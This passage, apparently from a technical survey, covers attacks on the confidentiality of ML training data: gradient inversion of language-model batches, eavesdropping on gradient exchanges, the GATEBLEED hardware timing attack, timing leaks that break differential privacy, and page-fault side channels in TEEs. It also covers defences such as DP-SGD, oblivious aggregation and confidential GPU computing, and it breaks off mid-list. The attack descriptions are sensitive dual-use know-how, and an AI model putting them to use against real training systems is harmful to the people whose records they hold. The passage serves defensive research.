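In the last example, different neurons mix the two records in different proportions, but every mixture lies in the plane that contains both records and the origin. The attacker can't read the records off directly but can test whether a candidate lies in that plane. With $T$ tokens in the batch, the plane becomes a space of at most $T$ dimensions. If $T$ is smaller than the model's width $d$, the number of dimensions in its vectors, a wrong candidate will almost certainly lie outside that space, and the attacker can rule it out.

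DAGER, an attack that Petrov and colleagues published in 2024, applies this test to candidate tokens and sequences. It works very well on clean gradients and fails when they are slightly inaccurate. Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, replaced the yes-or-no test with a gradual search for vectors close to the space. They attacked Gemma-3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters, using sequences of 16 tokens. The table gives the share of tokens recovered, in any order (more precisely, the ROUGE-1 score), after the researchers added random noise to every entry of the gradient:

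| Sequences in the batch | No noise | Noise of 0.00001 | Noise of 0.0001 | Noise of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8% | 97.4% | 94.1% | 71.1% |
| 2 | 98.9% | 89.8% | 49.6% | 38.1% |
| 4 | 99.1% | 92.9% | 42.2% | 27.8% |
| 8 | 92.2% | 83.9% | 27.8% | 19.4% |

DAGER recovered nothing once there was any noise. The low scores on the right of the table may come largely from common words, so an attacker might not be able to understand the text. Storing gradients in BF16, a less precise number format common in training, reduced the score for four sequences only slightly, from 99.1 to 94.5 percent.

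Attacks can also recover text from larger batches. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) first narrows down the likely tokens and uses a language model to help build plausible sentences from them. It then computes each sentence's gradient and looks for a small set of sentences whose gradients add up to the stolen one. Li and Li tested this on film reviews of up to 512 tokens, with the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J. At a batch size of 16, the reconstructions scored 76.4 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the text comes back in the right order. DAGER scored 31.6, and two older attacks scored less than 1. On the much smaller GPT-2, a batch of 16 reviews took 11 to 22 minutes on a desktop graphics card.

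Li and Li still recovered some meaningful text from batches of 128 reviews, which almost certainly contain more tokens than the model's width. Exceeding the width therefore makes an attack harder but does not rule it out.

### What this means for a large training run

A large run averages far more text than any of these experiments. Suppose a model has a width of 16,384 and each step uses 2,048 sequences of 8,192 tokens. The number of tokens is then

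$$2{,}048\times 8{,}192\approx 16.8\ \text{million},$$

or 1,024 times the width. The space that the attacker tests against would include every possible vector and rule out nothing. Li and Li's method would need to find the right 2,048 long documents among all plausible ones. Recovering a typical record from such an average seems out of reach for any published attack, and a larger model alone doesn't change that, because batches usually grow as well.

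However, the average exists only after the GPUs have combined their gradients. Before that, each GPU has a gradient for its own share of the batch. If that share is a single sequence of 8,192 tokens, the number of tokens is half the model's width, and the test could work in principle. Nobody appears to have tried it at that size. Many programs also add up the gradients of several sequences on each GPU before exchanging them, which puts the number of tokens back above the limit.

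Small fine-tuning jobs are much more exposed because their batches often contain only a few records. Many of these jobs use LoRA, which reduces computing needs by training small added matrices instead of changing the original model, but LoRA doesn't prevent inversion. *MineGrad* (2026) recovers the average of the word vectors at each position in a batch, then picks the vocabulary entries most similar to it. When the batch has only one record, that average is the vector of the actual word.

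### Where an attacker could get the gradients

An intruder with root, or anyone else who can read GPU memory, can copy the batch directly and doesn't need to reconstruct it from gradients. Gradients are useful mainly to an attacker who can see what leaves the GPU but can't read its memory.

The most promising place for an attacker to capture gradients is a link between GPUs or between machines. Some systems send all gradients to a central parameter server, which can invert each machine's gradient separately, as Zhu and colleagues point out. Others use ring all-reduce, in which each GPU receives a partial sum from its neighbour, adds its own gradient and passes the result on. An eavesdropper with access to the links on both sides of a GPU could recover that GPU's gradient by subtracting the incoming sum from the outgoing one. Encrypting the links prevents this eavesdropping where the hardware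 supports it.

The attacker also needs the model. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) lists full knowledge of the model's architecture and parameters among the standard assumptions. Every participant in federated learning has both, but an eavesdropper in a private cluster would have to obtain them separately, which is easiest at the start of a fine-tuning job that uses a public model.

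Checkpoints are a poorer source. The optimizer state for Adam includes a running average $m_t$ of past gradients, which with the usual setting is

$$m_t = 0.9\,m_{t-1}+0.1\,g_t .$$

The latest gradient, $g_t$, makes up only a tenth of the optimizer's running average, and the rest comes from earlier batches. An attacker with checkpoints from two consecutive steps could solve for $g_t$ exactly, but training programs normally save checkpoints hundreds of steps apart. After 100 steps, less than 0.003 percent of the older average remains, so subtracting it doesn't isolate any single batch. The first few steps are an exception because the average starts at zero and contains only a few batches. A developer who fine-tunes on very sensitive records with tiny batches should avoid saving the optimizer state early in the run, or protect those files as carefully as the records.

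None of these studies attacked a checkpoint. Li and Li came closest when they also recovered text from the total change in a model's parameters after several training steps on one participant's data.

### GATEBLEED

A timing attack reveals much less than a gradient, but it needs no access to anything the victim computes. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) uses one for membership inference, exploiting AMX, a matrix-multiplication unit that Intel builds into the cores of its recent Xeon server processors. To save power, the processor switches off more of this unit the longer it goes unused, and turning it back on takes time. A multiplication takes about 50 clock cycles if the unit is fully on and about 20,000 after a long enough idle period, with three intermediate latencies.

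An attacker whose program runs on the same core can time a multiplication of their own to learn whether the unit that performs it was used recently, since the multiplication is faster if it was. The attack needs no special permissions or access to the model's answers.

The delay can reveal membership only if the model processes training records differently from others. Kalyanapu and colleagues chose an early-exit language model, which stops partway through if it is already confident of its answer. Theirs had 24 layers and could stop after the twelfth. Models tend to be more confident about records they trained on, so a training record was more likely to end the computation early. This changed how recently the unit had been in use when the attacker measured it.

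The attack was right 81 percent of the time. It recognised 78 percent of the training records and wrongly flagged 16 percent of the others. How useful this is depends on what the attacker knows beforehand. If only one in 100 candidate records was in the training set, the chance that a flagged record really was there is

$$\frac{0.01\times0.78}{0.01\times0.78+0.99\times0.16}\approx 4.7\ \text{percent}.$$

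The attack is more informative about a person whom the attacker already strongly suspects of being in the dataset.

GATEBLEED's higher published scores measure how well it detects which parts of a model ran, not whether a record was in the training data. It detected whether an image model trained on handwritten digits had stopped processing a picture early in 99.7 percent of cases. It also identified which of two experts a mixture-of-experts model had used, with 100 percent accuracy, but one expert had at least eight more layers than the other, whereas experts in most large models are the same size. With a difference of three layers, accuracy fell to 69 percent, and with two it was no better than guessing.

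News coverage made GATEBLEED sound broader than it is. ITPro's *Researchers sound alarm over AI hardware vulnerabilities that expose training data* quotes a more precise description from Ghanbari, in which the attacker plugs in data and learns whether the system was trained on it. The attacker must already have the record, and observes the model answering a query after training has finished. The experiments don't show a record leaking during a training run. GATEBLEED is therefore a threat to a finished model, although it gets its information from the hardware instead of the model's answers.

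The attack is also limited to particular machines. The researchers used a fourth-generation Xeon, whereas large language models usually train and run on GPUs. In June 2024, Lenovo released server firmware that blocks the most serious variants. Keeping the matrix unit awake all the time removes the signal completely but increased power use by up to 12 percent, while keeping it asleep between operations slowed programs by 35 percent. Kalyanapu and colleagues consider it most practical to switch the unit off whenever the processor switches between programs, which increased power use by 2 to 12 percent.

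### What differential privacy protects

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single record from the result of a computation. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ by one record. A training method $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

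With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a negligible $\delta$, adding or removing a record can make any result at most about 10 percent more likely. With $\varepsilon=8$, it can make a result almost 3,000 times as likely, so the term "differentially private" means little without the value of $\varepsilon$.

The standard method for neural networks, DP-SGD, changes the training step in two ways. It shortens (clips) each record's gradient $g_i$ to a maximum length $C$, and it adds random noise to the sum:

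$$\tilde g=\frac1B\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i\,\min\!\Big(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\Big)+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2 I)\right).$$

Clipping limits how much one record can contribute, and the noise hides a contribution of that size. Without the noise, an attacker could still recover the record from a clipped gradient. The four numbers in the earlier example form a gradient of length 1.94, so a limit of 1 roughly halves all four, and dividing them still gives $(2,-1,3)$.

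Kalikman and colleagues say their attack works against noise like that of differential privacy, but the noise they tested was very light. With $C=1$, $\sigma=1$ and a batch of eight, DP-SGD adds noise of $1/8=0.125$ to each entry of the average gradient, 125 times the highest level in their reconstruction tests. Li and Li didn't test DP-SGD at all. The evidence therefore shows that a little noise isn't enough, but not that these attacks defeat properly calibrated DP-SGD. The main drawback of DP-SGD is the loss of accuracy. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, noise strong enough to stop their attack cut an image model's accuracy from 76 to 45 percent, though they added it without clipping and used a simpler set-up than modern private training.

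The guarantee also depends on where the program adds the noise. If each hospital or GPU adds noise before sending its gradient, the guarantee can cover what an eavesdropper sees. If the program adds noise only after combining the gradients, the links carry clipped gradients with no protection. Neither approach protects the plain copies of the records in memory.

Kalyanapu and colleagues argue that differential privacy doesn't stop GATEBLEED either, but that seems too pessimistic for a model trained with DP-SGD. Whether the model exits early on a query depends only on its parameters and the query, and the attacker already knows the query. Anything computed from a differentially private model without using the training data again has the same privacy guarantee as the model. With a small $\varepsilon$, the attacker could still see the early exit but would learn very little about membership from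 it.

### When the running time breaks the guarantee

Differential privacy limits only what the result of a computation reveals, so an attacker who can also measure how long the computation took may learn more than $\varepsilon$ allows. In 2011 Haeberlen, Pierce and Narayan showed this for databases that answer queries with differential privacy. An attacker could submit a query that ran noticeably longer if a certain person's record was present, and the delay revealed the record's presence despite the noise in the answer.

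Attackers can sometimes work out the noise as well. Some programs draw random noise by simulating coin tosses until the first head, so larger noise takes more tosses and more time. Jin, McMurtry and colleagues (2021), in *Are We There Yet?*, timed this step, estimated the noise and subtracted it from the published result. Their attack on a differentially private sum succeeded in up to 99.65 percent of cases. They didn't use it on DP-SGD, which draws noise for millions of parameters, so the total time would reveal little about any single value. However, DP-SGD had a different flaw. Computers can't represent every number, and the gaps sometimes showed which noise values were impossible. The researchers used these gaps to tell whether a batch contained a given record, with success rates of up to 92.56 percent.

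Kirschte, Peinemann and colleagues (2026), in *MammothDP*, provide the clearest example from training. They trained sets of decision trees, a common type of model for tables of data, with a strict guarantee of $\varepsilon=0.1$. Just from the training time, they detected an extra record in 29 percent of the runs that included it, with false alarms in only 0.2 percent of the others. If the guarantee had covered the running time, an attacker with that false-alarm rate could have detected at most

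$$e^{0.1}\times 0.2\ \text{percent}\approx 0.22\ \text{percent}.$$

Timing thus made the attacker about 130 times as successful as the guarantee seemed to allow. But the datasets contained only three records, so adding one greatly increased the computation. In a dataset of a million records, one more would add about a millionth to the running time, which normal variation between runs would probably hide.

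Even if the training runs inside a TEE, an attacker who controls the machine can stop the program before it records that it has used the data, then restart it to collect another timing, and repeat this many times. Kirschte and colleagues found that an earlier protection for such systems allowed this, because it limited how many results the program could release but not how often it could compute them. Their design updates a tamper-resistant record before each computation starts.

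One defence is to make the program take the same time whatever the data contains, and *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) recommends getting as close to this as possible. This is difficult, partly because gradients often contain numbers very close to zero, and multiplying these could take over 200 clock cycles instead of four on one Intel processor. To achieve it, Kirschte and colleagues replaced the arithmetic, the noise generator and every step that depended on a record's values, which made training between 1.6 and 69.4 times slower.

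A larger dataset takes longer to process, so processing time can reveal its size. Adding a random number of dummy records, typically within about 5,000 of a fixed number, hides the exact size. This adds little overhead for a dataset of 120,000 records. *Securing Unbounded Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks* (2025) also addresses datasets whose size is secret.

*A Framework for Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks* (Ratliff and Vadhan, 2024) describes an approach with less overhead. It lets the running time vary and adds a random delay before the program releases its result, just as differential privacy adds noise to the result. The developer needs to know only the largest difference in running time that one record can cause. The proofs assume an idealised computer on which every instruction takes equally long, and the paper leaves real processors to future work. A delay at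 the end also hides only the total time, so it doesn't protect against a co-tenant who watches each training step through a shared cache or GPU.

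## Memory access patterns and training code that hides them

A TEE stops the host's operating system from reading a training program's memory, but the operating system still manages that memory. It assigns each page a physical location, moves pages when space runs short and can interrupt the program at any moment. A dishonest operator can use this control to find out when the program uses a page. If a training record determines which page the program uses next, the operator learns something about the record.

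This kind of leak is much more practical for an operator than for a co-tenant, who has to infer these accesses from small, noisy delays.

### What an operator can see

Most research on the problem uses Intel SGX, a TEE that protects part of a single program's memory, called an enclave. The operating system still controls the enclave's page tables, and Xu, Cui and Peinado showed how to exploit this in *Controlled-Channel Attacks* (2015). The operating system marks one of the enclave's pages as missing. When the enclave next needs that page, the processor halts the program and reports a page fault. The operating system records which page caused the fault, restores it and lets the program continue. Repeating this gives the operator an ordered list of the pages the program used. *Inferring Fine-grained Control Flow Inside SGX Enclaves* (2016) notes that this channel, unlike cache timing, has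 no measurement noise.

Xu and colleagues recovered text and the outlines of JPEG pictures from programs that handled them behind this kind of protection. A JPEG decoder skips some steps in patches with little detail, so the code it runs roughly reveals where the edges are. Data-loader workers also decode pictures and look up words in tables, so an attack on them could reveal the training records even if every later step were safe. Data owners can reduce this risk by decoding pictures and converting text to tokens before sending them to the TEE, so that the workers only copy blocks of a fixed size.

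A page is 4 KiB and can hold 1,024 four-byte numbers, but a page fault doesn't show which of them the program used. Repeated use of the same page may not cause further faults, because the processor stores the page's location. Researchers have since found ways around both limits. *High-Resolution Side Channels for Untrusted Operating Systems* (Hähnel, Cui and Peinado) added two more side channels that only an operating system can use. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (Spielman, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) describes SGX-Step, a research tool that interrupts an enclave after every instruction, so an operator can count exactly how many instructions the program runs on each page. Cache attacks show which 64-byte cache line a program used, narrowing an access to 16 four-byte numbers.

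Switching to another TEE doesn't solve the problem. According to Spielman and colleagues, researchers have demonstrated single-stepping and page monitoring on AMD SEV and Intel TDX too. Both suit training jobs better because they protect a whole virtual machine, so the software inside needs no changes. Intel leaves it to developers to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets, so the defence has to be built into the training code.

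### How training data turns into addresses

In *Oblivious Multi-Party Machine Learning on Trusted Processors*, Ohrimenko, Schuster and colleagues (2016) studied how organisations could pool their data inside SGX to train a model together. They showed that several common learning algorithms leak data through their memory accesses, and rewrote the algorithms to prevent this.

Each node of a decision tree checks something about a record, such as whether the patient is over 60, and the program then moves to one of two further nodes. These nodes have different memory addresses, so the sequence of addresses reveals the result of each check. Matrix factorisation, a method behind many recommendation systems, keeps one row of numbers for each user and one for each film. The program uses the user's row and the film's row when it processes a rating, so an operator who watches the addresses learns who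 rated which film, but not the ratings.

Neural networks do something similar when they look up an embedding, the vector that represents a word fragment, product or user. If row $r$ of the table takes up $s$ bytes, its address is

$$\text{address}(r)=\text{start of table}+r\times s .$$

A row of 128 four-byte numbers takes up 512 bytes, so eight rows fit on a page. A page fault therefore narrows the row down to eight candidates, and a cache attack identifies it exactly. Language models have much longer rows. A row of 4,096 two-byte numbers fills two pages, so page faults alone can identify the token. An operator who knows the vocabulary, which is often public, could then read the training text token by token.

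That would count as reading the records themselves, but it is a calculation about what the addresses contain rather than a demonstrated attack on a training job. Large jobs usually look up embeddings on the GPU. If the GPU's driver runs inside the protected virtual machine, the host doesn't manage the GPU's page tables and can't use page faults in the same way. The risk is greater for jobs that run on a CPU and for recommendation models whose tables are too big for GPU memory.

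### What the positions in a sparse gradient reveal

The most thorough experiment on training data comes from federated learning. Each client often sends only the largest entries of its gradient, a method called top-$k$ sparsification that cuts traffic by a factor of 10 to 1,000. Each entry consists of a position and a value, and the server adds the value to a running total at that position. If the server does this inside a TEE, its operator can't read the gradients and so can't try to invert them, but the operator can still see which positions the program writes to.

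For example, suppose a model has six parameters and two clients each send two entries. Client A sends $(2,-0.9)$ and $(5,0.8)$, and client B sends $(2,0.5)$ and $(4,-0.6)$. The server writes to positions 2, 5, 2 and 4, producing the totals $(0,-0.4,0,-0.6,0.8,0)$. The operator sees none of these values but learns that client A's largest entries were at positions 2 and 5.

To make sense of the positions, the operator computes gradients on some labelled test pictures with the current model. Suppose the largest entries are at positions 2 and 5 for cats, 2 and 4 for dogs, and 1 and 6 for birds. A simple way to compare two sets of positions, $S$ and $T$, is the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of positions they share by the number that appear in either:

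$$J(S,T)=\frac{|S\cap T|}{|S\cup T|}.$$

For client A this gives 1 for cats, 1/3 for dogs and 0 for birds, so client A probably trained on cats.

Kato, Cao and Yoshikawa (2022), in *OLIVE*, tried this on simulated federated learning with 1,000 clients. In one test they used CIFAR-100, a public collection of small pictures in 100 categories, and gave each client pictures from only two. The model was a convolutional neural network (CNN), a standard type of image model, with about 200,000 parameters. Each client sent the top 1.25 percent of its gradient, or roughly 2,500 entries. The attack inferred the clients' categories with about 90 percent accuracy or better. Someone who guessed a client's two categories at random would be right once in

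$$\binom{100}{2}=4{,}950\ \text{tries}.$$

Stronger compression made the attack more accurate. When clients sent only 0.3 percent of the entries, the attack almost always succeeded, whereas at 10 percent it did poorly on CIFAR-100. Developers who choose a compression level to save bandwidth may not realise that it also affects how much client data leaks. Clients with many different labels were harder to attack, which is reassuring for large, varied datasets. But the attacker needed few resources. On MNIST, 100 labelled test pictures were enough, and in most tests the Jaccard comparison worked about as well as a neural network trained for the purpose.

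Kato and colleagues assumed that the operator could see the memory accesses, rather than capturing them from a running enclave. They also tested the attack with an operator who sees only cache lines, each of which covers 16 parameters, and its accuracy hardly changed. Page faults alone would probably not be enough to attack the model in that test, because its 62,006 parameters fit on about 61 pages. A client that sends a tenth of the parameters will touch nearly every page.

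The attack reveals facts about the records, such as their labels, without exposing the records themselves. This can still be serious because a label in a medical dataset may be a diagnosis.

Differential privacy doesn't prevent this leak if the server adds the noise after it has used the positions. Kato and colleagues ran the attack against differentially private training with a noise multiplier of 1.12 (the $\sigma$ in DP-SGD), and it worked almost as well as before. Multipliers above 4 began to reduce its success but left the model too inaccurate to be useful. Clients could instead choose the positions at random, which would reveal nothing about the data, but this trains a worse model than top-$k$, especially under strong compression.

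### A definition of oblivious

The other approach is to keep the compression and change how the server adds up the entries. Kato and colleagues use a formal definition of what this has to achieve. Let $\mathrm{Accesses}^{M}(\lambda,I)$ be the ordered list of memory accesses that algorithm $M$ makes on input $I$, where $\lambda$ is a security parameter that sets the level of protection. The algorithm is $\delta$-statistically oblivious if, for any two inputs $I$ and $I'$ of equal length,

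$$\mathrm{SD}\big(\mathrm{Accesses}^{M}(\lambda,I),\ \mathrm{Accesses}^{M}(\lambda,I')\big)\le\delta(\lambda).$$

SD is the statistical distance, which measures how well an observer who sees only the accesses could tell the two inputs apart. At 0 the accesses look the same for both inputs, and at 1 the observer can always tell which input it was. An algorithm is fully oblivious if $\delta$ is negligibly small.

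If clients in the six-parameter example sent complete gradients, the server would write to positions 1 to 6 in order, once for each client. The list would be the same for any data, so the distance would be 0. With sparse gradients, two inputs with different positions never produce the same list, so the distance is 1.

Obliviousness is stricter than differential privacy in one respect, because it applies to any two inputs of the same length and not only to datasets that differ by one record. It does not hide the length of the input, how long each access takes, or how much power the processor uses.

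### Four ways to hide an access

Programmers can hide a choice between two values with a conditional move, a processor instruction that copies a value only if a condition holds. The choice happens in the processor's registers, which the operator can't see. The program runs the same instructions whichever value is chosen, whereas a normal "if" would jump to different code depending on the secret.

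A program can hide which position in a table it updates by accessing every position. To add 0.8 to position 5 of 6, it reads and rewrites all six, using a conditional move so that only the fifth value changes. This full scan is simple and reliable, but the work grows with the size of the table.

An oblivious sort compares and swaps items in an order that doesn't depend on their values. One such sort for four items compares positions 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, 1 and 3, 2 and 4, and finally 2 and 3. This turns 4, 1, 3, 2 into 1, 2, 3, 4, and the same five comparisons sort any other four numbers. After each comparison, the program writes back both items, whether or not it swapped them. Kato and colleagues use Batcher's bitonic sort, a larger scheme of this type that takes on the order of $N\log^2 N$ steps for $N$ items.

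Oblivious RAM (ORAM) can hide the memory access pattern of any program. The best-known version, Path ORAM, stores the data in a binary tree and assigns each item to a random leaf. To use an item, the program reads everything on the path from the root to that leaf, assigns the item to a new random leaf and writes the path back. If the program uses the same item twice, the operator sees two random paths. With a million items, each path has about 20 levels, so every access becomes dozens of reads and writes.

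Path ORAM also needs a record of which item belongs to which leaf, and a small buffer for items that don't fit in the tree. Its designers assumed that nobody could watch accesses to either one. An operator can watch them when the program runs inside a TEE, so the program must hide them too, which slows it down further. Researchers call a program doubly oblivious if it hides its accesses both inside and outside the protected memory.

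### Adding up gradients without revealing positions

The simplest oblivious way to add up sparse gradients is to scan all $d$ parameters for each entry. With $n$ clients and $k$ entries per client, this takes about $nkd$ steps. Kato and colleagues' faster method avoids the scans by sorting the entries.

In the example with six parameters, the server first appends a zero entry for every position to the four entries it received, giving ten entries in which each position occurs at least once. An oblivious sort then puts equal positions next to each other. The server goes through the list once and adds up neighbouring entries with the same position, keeping each total in the last entry and turning the others into dummies (D in the table). It uses conditional moves to hide where one position ends and the next begins, because those boundaries would show how many clients had sent each position.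 A second oblivious sort moves the dummies to the end, and the server takes the first six entries.

| Stage | The ten entries |
|---|---|
| Received, with zeros added | (2, −0.9) (5, 0.8) (2, 0.5) (4, −0.6) (1, 0) (2, 0) (3, 0) (4, 0) (5, 0) (6, 0) |
| After the first sort | (1, 0) (2, −0.9) (2, 0.5) (2, 0) (3, 0) (4, −0.6) (4, 0) (5, 0.8) (5, 0) (6, 0) |
| After adding up | (1, 0) D D (2, −0.4) (3, 0) D (4, −0.6) D (5, 0.8) (6, 0) |
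| After the second sort | (1, 0) (2, −0.4) (3, 0) (4, −0.6) (5, 0.8) (6, 0) D D D D |

The totals are exact, so this defence doesn't reduce the model's accuracy. The method is fully oblivious because every step accesses memory in an order that depends only on the number of entries.

For a model with about a million parameters and 100 clients that each sent 1 percent of their gradient, the sorting method took a few seconds. It was more than ten times as fast as a version that used Path ORAM, and about ten times as fast as the full scan. Counting steps would suggest a bigger gap between sorting and scanning. A scan that handles a whole cache line at once needs

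$$\frac{10^{6}\times10^{6}}{16}\approx 6\times10^{10}\ \text{steps},$$

while sorting two million entries takes roughly $2\times10^{6}\times 21^2\approx 9\times10^{8}$. But a scan goes through memory in order, which processors do very efficiently, and the sort jumps between distant places. For a small model with many clients, the scan was the faster of the two.

The jumps also slowed the server when the entries didn't fit into the 96 MB of protected memory on Kato and colleagues' machine. In one test with 10,000 clients, adding up the gradients took 290 seconds. Handling the clients in groups of about 100 cut this to 10 seconds, because each group's entries fitted into the processor's cache. At that speed, operators have little reason to avoid the method for federated learning with models of this size.

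They also considered a weaker guarantee, meant to reduce overhead, that adds random dummy accesses to hide the real ones, much as differential privacy adds noise. It was a poor fit because the number of dummies grows with both $k$ and $d$, so the overhead would be higher than with full obliviousness.

### Training a very wide network

OLIVE protects only the sum, because the clients train on their own machines. *TENNOR* (Qu, Ateniese and colleagues, 2026) runs the whole training job inside Intel TDX. It trains networks with very wide output layers, such as a model that picks topics for a Wikipedia article from 325,056 categories and has one output neuron for each.

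Computing all these neurons for every article is slow. SLIDE, a 2020 training method, uses hashing to find and compute only those likely to respond strongly. One of its hash functions might compare features 2, 5 and 7 of a vector. If their values are 0.3, 0.9 and 0.4, the result is 5, because feature 5 has the largest value. Several such results form a signature, which determines the vector's bucket. SLIDE puts each neuron in a bucket according to its weights. An input tends to get the same signature as neurons whose weights rank the features in a similar order, so SLIDE looks for them in the input's bucket.

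Because two similar vectors can still get different signatures, SLIDE keeps 50 separate hash tables. Qu and colleagues use only one and also search neighbouring buckets, which they find by replacing some of the results with the second- or third-largest feature. In the example, 5 could become 7 or 2. With five hash functions and up to three replacements, the program searches

$$1+\binom51 2+\binom52 2^2+\binom53 2^3=131\ \text{buckets per input}.$$

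SLIDE leaks data because its choice of bucket depends on the input. TENNOR hides this choice by reversing the search. It collects the requests from all 32 inputs in a batch, then goes through every bucket in a fixed order and copies the neurons into the matching requests, using the same tools as OLIVE. Dummy neurons pad all buckets to the same size. After the training step, TENNOR writes the updated neurons back in another pass of the same kind.

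Qu and colleagues compared TENNOR with a version of SLIDE that kept its neurons and buckets in Path ORAM. The table shows the results with 44 threads (parts of a program that run in parallel) and a batch of 32:

| Dataset | Output neurons | Path ORAM version, per batch | TENNOR, per batch | Speed-up | TENNOR, estimated time per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki10-31K | 30,938 | 2.6 hours | 4 minutes | 37 times | 31 hours |
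| Amazon-Sub | 92,814 | 16 hours | 12 minutes | 83 times | 11 days |
| Wiki-325K | 325,056 | 208 hours | 26 minutes | 470 times | 2.8 years |

These speed-ups overstate TENNOR's advantage because the Path ORAM version ran on a single thread. TENNOR used eight threads and was 14, 27 and 157 times as fast. Parallel work could account for much of the smallest gain but not the largest. However, the Path ORAM version gave less protection than TENNOR, because SLIDE's own calculations still depended on the input.

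A comparison with Path ORAM doesn't measure how much slower TENNOR is than unprotected training. TENNOR is still very slow in absolute terms. A small job may be feasible, but one pass through Wiki-325K would take 2.8 years. Larger batches don't help, because sorting takes up most of the time and sorting time grows faster than the batch size. At a batch size of 64, the speed-up on Amazon-Sub with 44 threads fell from 83 to 33.

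The new hashing method hardly affected accuracy. On four datasets, models trained with one table came close to those trained with 50, and in several cases almost matched them after about ten epochs. Qu and colleagues ran this test outside the TEE and without the oblivious code, reasoning that hiding accesses doesn't change the results. That is mostly right, but when too many neurons belong in one bucket, TENNOR sets some aside until it next rebuilds the table, which can affect which neurons it trains in the meantime.

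A more serious gap in TENNOR is that it hides the values of the input features but not which features are non-zero. If each feature stands for a word, the operator could learn which words a document contains. If the features are medical codes, the operator could learn a patient's diagnoses. Qu and colleagues describe an addition that closes this gap by processing every feature, including the zeros. It would add at most 0.07 percent to the running time, though the times in the table don't include it. It should be on by default for private records.

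They also exclude attacks that use timing or power or that restore an old state of the machine. An operator can measure all of these to some extent, so TENNOR closes the memory-access channel but leaves other side channels open when training in a TEE.

### Ordinary libraries also leak

Even carefully written source code can leak secret data if the compiler, which translates it into machine instructions, adds a jump that depends on that data. Qu and colleagues wrote their most sensitive operations directly in machine instructions and switched off compiler optimisation for the rest as a precaution.

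Spielman and colleagues found a case where switching off compiler optimisation created a leak. They examined ReLU, a common activation function (a simple calculation that each neuron applies to its result) that replaces negative numbers with zero. In the version of TensorFlow for small devices, the optimised code for ReLU contained no jumps, but the unoptimised code did, and an operator could tell from the number of instructions executed whether the input was positive. Developers therefore have to check the finished machine code, though this finding doesn't mean that TENNOR leaks.

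Other activation functions leak because they call the exponential function. The version in SGX's standard library handles inputs in 11 different ways, with different numbers of instructions. For instance, it stops early if the input is above about 88.72, because the result would be too large to store. Suppose an attacker multiplies a hidden weight by inputs of their choice and finds that the early stop begins at an input of 3.2164. The weight must then be

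$$\frac{88.72168}{3.2164}\approx 27.584 .$$

Spielman and colleagues used this to attack a small network running in SGX that predicted insurance costs. They recovered all 1,200 parameters of its first layer, with an average error below 1 percent after about 20 queries per parameter. Deeper layers were harder because the attacker can't freely choose their inputs, and the team recovered only partial information about one deeper layer in a second network.

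This attack reveals the parameters of a network that has already finished training, not its training data. During training, an attacker usually can't choose the inputs and would learn only the rough size of some intermediate values. The result matters more because it shows that a basic mathematical function in a standard library can leak a network's parameters, even though developers often assume such libraries are safe to run in a TEE. In Spielman and colleagues' survey, PyTorch's sigmoid function also accessed memory in a pattern that depended on its input. Its softmax function was safe only if the processor reported that it supported certain fast instructions, and in SGX the operator can often falsify that report. TensorFlow's ordinary CPU version passed every test in the survey, apparently because its developers had optimised it for speed.

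### Where modern models leak

Most of the arithmetic in training is safe from this kind of attack. When a program multiplies two matrices, the order of its memory accesses depends only on the matrices' sizes, as does its timing. The accesses therefore reveal the model's layer sizes and the batch size but very little about the records, unless the program skips zeros to save time.

Embeddings are the main exception. The backward-pass update reveals as much as the lookup, because only the rows the batch used need to change. Qu and colleagues identify models with embeddings as especially vulnerable.

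For language models, a full scan would be a cheap solution. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and rows of 4,096 numbers, scanning the table takes

$$32{,}000\times4{,}096\approx 1.3\times10^{8}\ \text{multiplications per token}.$$

A model with seven billion parameters needs about $7\times10^{9}$ multiplications per token in the forward pass, so the scan would add about 2 percent. In a recommendation model with a hundred million products, each lookup would scan a table more than 3,000 times as long, which is far too slow. Such models need some form of ORAM. ORAM is easier to use in training than in answering live queries, because the order of upcoming records is known in advance. LAORAM, a 2023 design that Qu and colleagues mention, uses that order to group future accesses.

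Mixture-of-experts models reintroduce the leak, because the text determines which experts' parameters the program uses. The safest defence is to run every expert on every token. For a model that has 64 experts and normally uses two per token, this multiplies the experts' work by 32. A design that needs less computation would give each expert a fixed number of tokens, add dummies where there are too few, and use an oblivious sort to move the tokens to their experts and back. The operator would then see the same memory accesses for any text. This would combine methods that already work in OLIVE and TENNOR, but its overhead on a large model would have to be measured. Tokens beyond an expert's limit would also go unprocessed, which could reduce accuracy.

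Oblivious code still reveals the length of a record. Joining documents and cutting them into equal pieces hides lengths from a co-tenant. It also hides them from an operator, as long as the program does this before the data reaches the TEE or in a way that doesn't depend on the lengths.

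## Confidential computing for training: how it works and what it costs

Hiding memory accesses is only worthwhile inside a TEE, because on an ordinary machine the operator can read the records directly. For training on GPUs, the TEE combines a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts, with one or more GPUs in a confidential mode. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP provide such virtual machines, and NVIDIA's confidential mode needs one of the two.

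### From an encrypted virtual machine to the first batch

Suppose a hospital wants to train a model on a cloud company's GPUs. It uploads its scans in encrypted form and keeps the key. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe how NVIDIA's part of the system starts up. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, describe a full design that ends with the release of the key. Together, the job goes through these steps:

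1. The operator switches the GPU to confidential mode and resets it. The GPU then loads only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and blocks the host from its protected memory.
2. The operator starts the virtual machine. The processor encrypts the machine's memory and records a hash (a short fingerprint) of the software that loads.
3. The GPU driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, agrees on secret keys with the GPU. They use a Diffie-Hellman exchange, a method for creating a shared key over a connection that others can watch.
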